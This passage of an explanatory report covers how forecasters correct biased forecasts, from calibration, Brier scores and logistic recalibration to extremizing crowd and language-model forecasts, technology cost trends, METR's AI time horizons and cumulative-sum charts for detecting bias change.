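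The Federal Reserve was also influencing the inflation it was forecasting. It raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4 percent by December, and each policymaker's projection assumes the interest rates that he or she thinks appropriate. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in inflation came from those rate rises. But unlike a weather forecaster, the Fed was trying to make its projections come true, which could make them more accurate.

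A correction based on revisions would have been gentler. Between December 2020 and December 2021, the projection for 2022 rose by 0.7 points. With a K of 1, as in the example of the half-updated survey, a forecaster would have added 0.7 to get 3.3 percent, reducing the error from +2.9 to +2.2. The projection for 2023 rose by 0.8 over the following year, so she would have forecast 3.9 percent instead of 3.1, and the error would have grown from −0.4 to −1.2. Over those two years, this correction has a lower average squared error than both the raw projections and the intercept correction. But two forecasts are too few to show that it works better in general, and the K of 1 was chosen for convenience in the example, not estimated from the Federal Reserve's record.

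## How are probability forecasts corrected from a track record?

A forecaster can measure how far each inflation projection missed because inflation is a number. Many other forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that a law will pass this year. With 1 for passing and 0 for not passing, the error is +0.3 if the law passes and −0.7 if it doesn't. Neither error shows whether 70 percent was a good forecast. Judging that takes a set of forecasts and their outcomes.

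### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) calls this a natural minimum requirement for forecasts that guide decisions. Recalibration replaces each probability she states with how often the events she gave that probability have happened in the past.

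Suppose a forecaster has answered 100 yes-or-no questions and used only four probabilities.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

The forecaster's average forecast was 50 percent and half the events happened, so her bias is zero. But she is overconfident, since the events she called 10 percent likely happened 20 percent of the time.

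Good calibration doesn't make a forecaster useful. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes someone who predicts a 25 percent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 25 percent of days. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Someone who says 2 percent before every event that happens and 1 percent before every event that doesn't is terribly calibrated, but anyone who knew her habits could tell from her forecasts which events would happen.

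The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared error of the probabilities, so 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration part − resolution part + uncertainty

The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The resolution part is the average squared gap between the frequency in each row of the table and the overall frequency, so it is large when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. (This sense of "resolution" is unrelated to a question resolving.) Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the questions.

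In the example every gap is 0.1, so the calibration part is 0.01. The resolution part is 0.058 and the uncertainty is 0.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.202. Perfect recalibration would lower it only to 0.192, and she would need better information to improve further.

### A shift and a slope

With enough questions, a forecaster could read the corrections straight from the table. Most records are too small for that, so forecasters usually fit a smooth curve with two numbers. This is logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling:

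logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability and p′ is the corrected one. The equation resembles economists' regression of outcomes on forecasts, but on the logit scale. The fitted a and b are the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

| Stated probability | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 2 | a = 0, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 1% | 25% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
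| 90% | 96% | 99% | 75% |

The intercept a corrects one-sided error by moving every probability in the same direction. The slope b corrects overconfidence or underconfidence. A slope above 1 moves probabilities away from 50 percent to correct a forecaster who is too cautious, and a slope below 1 moves them towards 50 percent to correct one who is too bold.

In the 10 percent row, an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.5 give nearly the same correction, raising the forecast to 23 and 25 percent. If a forecaster has made only low forecasts, and the events happened more often than she said, she may be overconfident or she may lean towards "no". Her record fits both explanations, but the two corrections would move a new forecast of 90 percent in opposite directions.

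For the forecaster with 100 questions, the best fit is a = 0 and b = 0.61. It changes 90 percent to 79 percent and 70 percent to 63 percent, and lowers her Brier score from 0.2020 to 0.1923. Any positive slope keeps her forecasts in the same order, so the resolution part of the score doesn't change.

### What "yes" means

Reversing a question doesn't change the effect of the slope. If "Will the bill pass?" becomes "Will the bill fail?", a forecast of 70 percent becomes 30 percent and its logit changes sign, so multiplying by b gives the same corrected probability that the bill passes. But a positive intercept raises the probability of passing under the first wording and the probability of failing under the second.

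Suppose a forecaster underestimates AI progress by 0.5 logits on every question, so that when she gives faster progress a 50 percent chance, it happens 62 percent of the time. Half her questions have the form "Will an AI system pass this test by June?" and half have the form "Will this test still be unsolved in June?" Among her 50 percent forecasts, the answer is yes to 62 percent of the "pass" questions and 38 percent of the "unsolved" ones, which averages 50 percent. A regression on the raw answers would therefore give an intercept of zero. Recoding the forecasts and answers so that "yes" always means faster progress gives an intercept of +0.5.

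An intercept has meaning only if somebody has coded the questions so that "yes" always points in the same direction, preferably before seeing the outcomes. Baron and colleagues fitted a slope without an intercept partly because some of their questions could not be coded this way. For example, neither answer is the "yes" when the question is which party will win an election.

*OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for a lean towards good or bad outcomes. Fourteen leaned towards optimism and two towards pessimism, so a single intercept fitted to all 16 would make the two pessimistic models' forecasts worse. The lean disappeared when the scenario stated how often such events occur, because the models then repeated that figure.

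### Why averages of forecasters are too cautious

In the Good Judgment Project, a study funded by a US intelligence research agency, more than 2,000 people estimated the probabilities of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Baron and colleagues found that the group's average forecasts were too close to 50 percent.

One reason an average of forecasts can be too close to 50 percent is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100 percent. Suppose the best available forecast is 90 percent and three people estimate it with errors of −1.2, 0 and +1.2 logits (units of log-odds). Their forecasts are 73, 90 and 97 percent. The errors cancel in logits, but the average probability is 87 percent because the same error moves a 90 percent forecast further down than up. The median is still 90 percent.

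The other cause is missing information, which affects the median too. Each forecaster knows she has seen only part of the evidence, so she sensibly stays nearer to 50 percent, but the group as a whole has seen more. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two people each see a different flip, and both flips land heads. Each should now put the chance of heads at 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. The average of the two forecasts is 2/3, and a slope of about 1.6 turns that into 3/4. The slope corrects for the averaging, since neither person made a mistake.

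"Extremizing" means pushing an average forecast closer to 0 or 1. Baron and colleagues did this with a formula equivalent to logistic recalibration with a = 0, and looked for the slope that gave the lowest Brier score on 80 questions from the project's first year. For each question, they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise.

| Forecast | Best slope b | Brier score, no correction | Brier score, best slope |
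|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts' median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts' average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts' median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The gains range from 9 to 29 percent. The pattern fits both explanations, since medians needed less correction than averages, and experts, who presumably felt they were missing less information, needed less than non-experts. But the slopes were fitted and scored on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

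*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a method with one adjustable number. The method averages the logits (log-odds) of the forecasts, which avoids distortion near 0 and 1, and then moves the combined probability away from 50%. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, it beat several widely used ways of combining them.

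### When pushing outwards backfires

If the two people had watched the same flip of the coin, 2/3 would have been the right answer and any adjustment would have made it worse. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this contrast to explain that averaging suits forecasters whose evidence overlaps heavily, and extremizing suits those with separate evidence. A group whose members all read the same three newspapers is therefore better suited to averaging, however large it is.

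Extremizing also makes forecasts worse when they are already too bold. Baron and colleagues mention later data in which the best slope was below 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, 2017) shows that the best combined forecast is sometimes less extreme than the average.

The break-even condition from the first section applies exactly to any group of forecasts that give the same probability. A slope of 1.73 turns a 70 percent forecast into 81 percent. This lowers the Brier score only if the events happen more than about 76 percent of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 72 percent of the time, the original forecasts were slightly too cautious, but the correction still worsens the score.

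The correction also depends on the point from which the average is pushed. Neyman and Roughgarden push it away from the prior, the probability one would give before seeing any evidence, which need not be 50 percent. Suppose events of some kind happen 10 percent of the time and the group's average for a new one is 30 percent. The evidence has raised the probability, so more of it should raise the probability further. A slope of 1.73 raises the forecast to 54 percent when measured from 10 percent, but lowers it to 19 percent when measured from 50 percent. Pushing away from the prior is the same as logistic recalibration with a = (1 − b) × logit(prior), here +1.6, so a forecaster who fixes the intercept at zero is assuming a prior of 50 percent, even if unintentionally.

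Extremizing is still a reasonable default for a diverse group. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, within a model of how forecasters share information, that moving a certain kind of average slightly towards 0 or 1 is more likely to improve it than to worsen it, as long as the forecasters don't all have the same amount of information. The result doesn't cover adjustments as large as a slope of 2 or 3.

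### Recalibrating AI forecasting systems

Developers have applied the same corrections to forecasts made by language models. The best-documented case is the system in Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), *AIA Forecaster*, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently, and another copy runs further searches to settle their disagreements. The last step applies a slope of √3, or about 1.73, with no intercept. Alur and colleagues took this slope from Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical work to avoid tuning the system to the questions they tested it on.

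Alur and colleagues extremize forecasts, or move them closer to 0 or 100 percent, because language models hedge. Asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later, the model estimated a 0.13 percent chance per week of someone breaking it, but then lowered its answer from 98 to 97 percent to allow for unknowns. Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes from training on human feedback. They tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

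| Correction | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | |
| Fixed slope of 1.73 | 0.1076 | −5.6% |
| Fitted on the other questions in the same set | 0.1071 | −6.1% |
| Fitted on a different set of questions | 0.1104 | −3.2% |

The last row is closest to what a forecaster with a past record would do, and it has about half the gain. The best slope for these questions was 2.27, which nobody could have known beforehand. The gain from the fixed slope may also be a little overstated, because the report gives the same 0.1076 for the complete system, and the copy that settles disagreements had already lowered the score to 0.1125 before any recalibration.

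Newer models have gained less from this correction. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the slope of 1.73 to GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. By the break-even condition, the best slope for these forecasts was probably below about 1.4, halfway between 1 (no correction) and 1.73. Averaging ten runs of the model instead lowered the score by 6.6 percent. Both the model and the questions differed from those in the 2025 test, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain.

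Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no statistically clear gain from recalibrating a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recalibrating an earlier version based on Kimi K2.5 gained 1.48 points on a 100-point scale derived from the Brier score, but only 0.72 points when the model could also see a crowd forecast. Murphy suggests that the crowd forecast had already corrected much of the error. Giving each source of questions its own intercept raised the gains to 1.80 and 0.98 points, which makes sense if the model's bias differs between, say, prediction-market questions and questions about share prices.

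Recalibration helps most with models that have no training for the task. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated seven models' probabilities, which lowered Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four untrained models and by at most 0.007 for the three trained ones. Recalibration hardly changed how well any model ranked the cases, and the best trained model still had a better Brier score afterwards, at 0.171 against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5. The fit needed known answers from the same field, so the paper presents these gains as an upper limit on what recalibration can repair, not as a usable method.

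A correction can improve forecasts more if it uses new information. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) trained a calibrator on human forecasts as well as outcomes. The calibrator lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and improved the ranking of the questions. Human forecasters still scored much better, at 0.061.

A slope fitted to one language model reflects how much that model hedges. The next model may hedge less, just as a new version of a weather model may not share the old one's bias. Developers can have the new model forecast past questions, as weather forecasters do with reforecasts, but only questions that resolved after its training data end, and only if its searches don't reveal the answers. When Alur and colleagues tried OpenAI's OSS-120b, it appeared to score better than any other model, but they then found that 17 percent of its news searches had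 revealed something about the outcomes, affecting 57 percent of the questions.

### How many resolved questions are enough?

The answer depends on the size of the miscalibration and on which probabilities the forecaster uses. When they are spread evenly around 50 percent, as in the example with 100 questions, the standard errors are approximately

standard error of a = 1/√(sum of p′(1 − p′))

standard error of b = 1/√(sum of p′(1 − p′) × logit(p)²)

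where each sum runs over all the questions. For that forecaster they come to 0.23 for a and 0.14 for b, and they shrink with the square root of the number of questions. As with a simple average of errors, a full correction helps on average only if the miscalibration is larger than the standard error. The table applies this rule to forecasters who use the same mix of probabilities.

| True miscalibration | Effect of the right correction | Questions before correcting helps on average | Questions before it is two standard errors from none |
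|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.6 | 90% becomes 79% | about 12 | about 50 |
| b = 0.8 | 90% becomes 85% | about 60 | about 230 |
| a = 0.3 | 50% becomes 57% | about 60 | about 230 |
| a = 0.1 | 50% becomes 52.5% | about 520 | about 2,100 |

A few dozen questions can therefore reveal gross overconfidence, but detecting a modest lean towards "no" takes hundreds. Questions about rare events provide much less information. With 100 forecasts of 2 percent, only about two of the events happen, and the standard error of *a* is about 0.7.

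Adding forecasters doesn't make up for having too few questions. The Good Judgment slopes were estimated from thousands of forecasters but only about 80 outcomes. Baron and colleagues report an error of 0.05 for the experts' slope of 2.43, but that is the spread of the estimates they got by leaving out one question at a time. Those estimates barely differ because they share nearly all their data. The usual conversion multiplies the spread by about 9 for a sample of this size, which gives a standard error near 0.45 and a plausible range for the slope of about 1.5 to 3.3.

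All these counts assume independent questions, but a single powerful new model might determine the answers to many questions about AI test scores. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.1, an intercept estimated from 100 questions is about as precise as one estimated from nine independent questions.

One method fits a and b to the whole record and lets each category of questions depart from that fit only as far as its own data justify. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this in a backtest that uses only earlier outcomes at each step. A category with n resolved questions gets a weight of n/(n + 50) on its own a and b, and the rest of the weight goes to the overall fit. The category's own weight is 17 percent with 10 questions, 50 percent with 50, and 90 percent with 450. The paper also tested isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve rather than only those defined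 by two numbers. On 4,974 questions it scored 0.0756, against 0.0757 for the two-number version, so there was little reason to use a more elaborate method even with thousands of questions.

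## Can a fitted trend replace a biased expert forecast?

Uplifts and recalibration adjust an expert's forecast. A forecaster can instead extend the trend in past outcomes, which requires a record of the quantity itself but not of the expert's errors. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on technology costs, because many cost records go back decades.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, for aircraft, that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output, Q, is the number of units ever made. As a formula,

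cost = c₁ × Q^(−w)

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so with w at 0.32 the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling. The resulting line is an experience curve, and the usual explanation for it is that manufacturers learn by producing.

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage d every year, however much anyone produces:

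cost after t years = c₀ × (1 − d)^t

Suppose a battery costs £100 today, cumulative output doubles every three years, and each doubling has cut the cost by 20 percent. In nine years output will have doubled three times, so Wright's law gives 100 × 0.8³, or £51. A fall of 20 percent every three years is about 7.2 percent a year, and Moore's law with that annual rate also gives £51. The two forecasts differ only if cumulative output starts doubling at a different rate. If it takes six years to double instead of three, Wright's law gives £72 and Moore's law still gives £51.

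### Backtests on old technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, the researchers fitted every formula to the data up to then and forecast later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, so the two laws usually gave nearly the same forecast. A formula that combined them fitted the past well but made large, erratic errors on later data, and the researchers dropped it.

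*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two laws had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so a forecaster who gets the same answer from both learns little more than she would from one.

Nagy and colleagues drew a line through all the past costs and extended it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead and applied the average past rate of change, which was more accurate on average, especially for the near future. It works like the intercept correction that economists use, because it assumes that the latest departure from the line will last. They also derived how the error should grow. On a logarithmic scale,

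expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a year's random change, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. In the last bracket, τ comes from random changes that accumulate year by year, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate of change, which is added again with each year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. In their fitted relationship, K is about 0.1 for a technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year. The table uses the formula to show the factor by which a forecast would typically miss.

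| Years ahead | Typical miss, trend from 5 yearly changes | Typical miss, trend from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 4.1 times | 2.0 times |

Real errors were somewhat larger than the formula predicted, because shocks in successive years tended to go the same way. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula agreed well with errors from thousands of backtested forecasts. They included only technologies that had improved significantly over the whole record, which left 53 out of 66 and excluded nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster partway through the record couldn't have known which ones to exclude, so the test doesn't cover the risk of extending a trend that is about to stop.

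### Solar power

The cost of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond put the average fall since 1980 at about 10 percent a year. Expert errors in energy have gone in both directions. Forecasts of solar costs were too high, while Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

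*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) compiles 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from models that researchers use to plan energy policy. They averaged 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs fell by 15 percent a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would cost about $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, $54 at 6 percent, and $20 at the actual rate.

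Continuing the 10 percent trend would have given a forecast of $35. Its error of −$15 is about a quarter the size of the average projection's −$57, but it has the same sign. The comparison slightly favours the trend, because the 10 percent rate is for modules, and the rest of a solar installation had not become cheaper as quickly.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) makes a more systematic comparison. For six energy technologies, it compares past expert forecasts with forecasts generated from Wright's and Moore's laws for the same starting dates, and checks both against 2019 costs. The trend forecasts were closer to the outcomes, and their ranges contained the outcomes more often. However, every method underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that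 policies and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the errors had a shared cause, and the six technologies count for fewer than six independent tests. One of the researchers, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, cautions that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies.

Social pressure may explain part of the experts' error. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though solar had done it. Such a bias could last a long time, and the pessimism does seem to have persisted. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, particularly for solar panels and batteries. But the fall in solar prices has not been steady. Module prices rose in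 early 2021, when the price of polysilicon, their main raw material, soared.

### A stable growth rate instead of a stable bias

Correcting an expert's forecast assumes that her bias does not change over time. Extending a trend instead assumes that the growth rate does not change. If the fitted rate is g and the real rate is g′, the error on a logarithmic scale after τ years is (g′ − g) × τ. The error grows in proportion to τ, so a small change in the rate that matters little next year matters a great deal in ten years.

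The break-even condition applies to rates too. The experts forecast that solar costs would fall 2.6 percent a year and the trend implied 10 percent, so the trend is more accurate if costs fall by more than about 6.4 percent a year. The decline could have slowed by a third from the trend's rate and the trend would still have been more accurate. A trend can also be updated every year with new cost data, whereas a correction for ten-year forecasts can't be estimated until the first error is known ten years later.

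A growth rate might change because of a technology's stage of maturity, shortages of materials or physical limits on performance (Gambhir, 2021). Projections also depend on how the forecaster sets up the calculation. In *The structure of technological learning* (2026), projections for equipment that makes hydrogen from water differed materially depending on whether experience in one region, or with one design, was assumed to lower costs elsewhere too, even when the percentage fall in cost per doubling of experience was the same.

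A new technology may have no trend to fit. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues used instead. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much they need customizing, because experts judge these things more reliably than future costs. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For three technologies with known histories, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

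### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI system six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

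In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend resembles Moore's law, but it tracks ability instead of cost. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks and put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes. Extending the seven-month trend (196 days) from there gives 365/196, or 1.86, doublings in a year, and a forecast of about 3.6 hours for February 2026 (2^1.86 ≈ 3.6). That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at about 12 hours. The error is +8.4 hours, and the outcome was 3.3 times the forecast. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting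 harder to measure AI performance*), but even 5 hours is above the forecast.

The January update also gave doubling times for shorter periods. The last column applies each of them to the same starting point.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year after a 1-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours |

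The forecaster could not have used the two faster trends in early 2025, because METR fitted them to models that came out later that year, but METR's original report did mention that progress might have sped up. People who forecast by judgement made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast AI progress for 2026 in mid-January. Within weeks, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

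Using only the latest data isn't a safe rule either, as the 89-day trend would have overshot the 12-hour estimate by 5 hours. By the break-even condition, the 89-day trend is more accurate than the seven-month trend if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is above about 8 hours, and METR's range includes values on both sides of that. A one-year miss by a factor of 3.3 also doesn't prove that the growth rate had changed. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical one-year miss by a factor of about 3.6 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, when the trend is fitted to five yearly changes. METR's early series was smoother, though, so a miss of this size is more surprising there.

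Other evidence does point to faster growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 METR investigation of Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The cause matters to a forecaster choosing a growth rate for 2027, because spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely.

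### When the measure runs out

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026 and put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a system usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and few of its tasks were long enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set were rated at eight hours or more of human work. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest.

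This undermines a trend's main advantage, which is that new outcomes keep correcting it. Even the seven-month trend, starting from 12 hours in February 2026, reaches 16 hours in under three months. After that, the same tasks can't show whether the slow or the fast forecast was right.

Earlier estimates are uncertain too. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days with the old tasks. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

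ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human task times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the ratios between them don't change, so neither does the doubling time. The analysis is an unrefereed blog post, and it couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time.

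Time horizons measure AI ability by how long tasks take people, and that scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a trend fitted to the first range should overpredict growth in the second. Horizons grew faster anyway, which suggests that the underlying improvement sped up by more than the change in doubling time implies.

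METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the AI systems did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

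### Epoch's case against extrapolation alone

The research organisation Epoch AI published an argument against relying on trends in March 2025, just as METR's seven-month figure came out. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that people who extrapolate tend to picture future AI as a better version of present AI, and so miss abilities that don't exist yet. In an influential 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write out the rules. A 2016 list in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could do included neither programming nor answering questions.

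For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil would reason from the human brain, which shows that some learning algorithm can match people with a known amount of computing power. Evolution found that algorithm using at most about 10⁴⁵ calculations. Erdil estimates that people have used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ calculations on AI so far and expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the next three powers of ten cover 3/15 of the range, a 20 percent chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he thinks the true figure is significantly higher.

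Part of this argument doesn't count against METR's trend. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some degree, which are the tasks a time horizon measures. Frey and Osborne misjudged which tasks resemble current ones, and they fitted no growth rate. Erdil's own method has no record of resolved forecasts to correct it with. Its 20 percent estimate falls to 16 percent if the range starts at 10²⁶, and rises to 50 percent if the range ends at 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵.

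His objection has more force when a forecaster uses the trend to predict something other than test results. Erdil worries that such forecasts will be too low, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found them much too high, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Systems succeeded 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's times are for people new to a task, and specialists may be up to ten times faster, but adjusting for this would still leave a gap of three or four times. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap by dividing METR's trend by a fixed factor, but at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026, because the length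 of real tasks that AI could handle grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizon.

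## How can one tell that a forecaster's bias has changed?

A fixed correction factor fitted in June 2026 to the gap between METR's trend and the real tasks AI handled at OpenAI would have been out of date by October. Any correction goes out of date once the bias changes. But a forecaster sees only her errors, not the bias behind them, so she has to judge whether a few unusual errors reflect a real change or chance.

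A bias can drift, as when a forecaster whose forecasts were 8 points too low slowly learns and is 7 points too low the next year and 6 the year after. Recent errors are then the best guide, and the decaying average that weather services use will follow the drift with some delay. A bias can also change suddenly, for example when everyone in a survey reads the same alarming report and raises their forecasts at once. Errors from before the change then no longer indicate the current bias.

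Bias can change because the mix of people or questions changes, even if no forecaster does. Suppose 15 of a survey's 20 respondents run 12 points low and the other five have no bias. The survey then runs 9 points low on average. If only five of the 20 respondents a few years later are of the low-running type, it runs 3 points low. The organisers can anticipate this from the list of respondents before any question resolves. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives a related example of someone who always predicts a country's average growth. Her forecasts are too low in booms and too high in recessions, and her errors change only because the economy does.

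### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories use a cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, to notice when a machine has slipped out of adjustment. It works equally well on forecast errors. Suppose the test-score forecaster from the first section now adds 8 points to every forecast, and her random errors have a standard deviation of 8 points (rounded from 8.6). While the bias lasts, her corrected forecasts are right on average. If it vanishes, they will be 8 points too high. After each outcome she does the following:

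1. Take the error of the corrected forecast and reverse its sign, so that a forecast that was too high counts as positive.
2. Divide by 8, the standard deviation.
3. Subtract an allowance, k, of 0.5.
4. Add the result to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it falls below zero.

If the sum exceeds a limit of h = 5, she concludes that the bias has shrunk. In this invented series, the bias disappears after question 4.

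| Question | Raw error | Error after adding 8 points | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +4 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | −6 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | +14 | +6 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −10 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | +6 | −2 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | −12 | −20 | +2.00 | 2.50 |
| 8 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 9 | +8 | 0 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −14 | +1.25 | 3.25 |
| 11 | +2 | −6 | +0.25 | 3.50 |
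| 12 | −10 | −18 | +1.75 | 5.25 |

The sum passes 5 at question 12, eight questions after the change. The usual estimate of when the change happened is the last question at which the sum was zero, here question 4.

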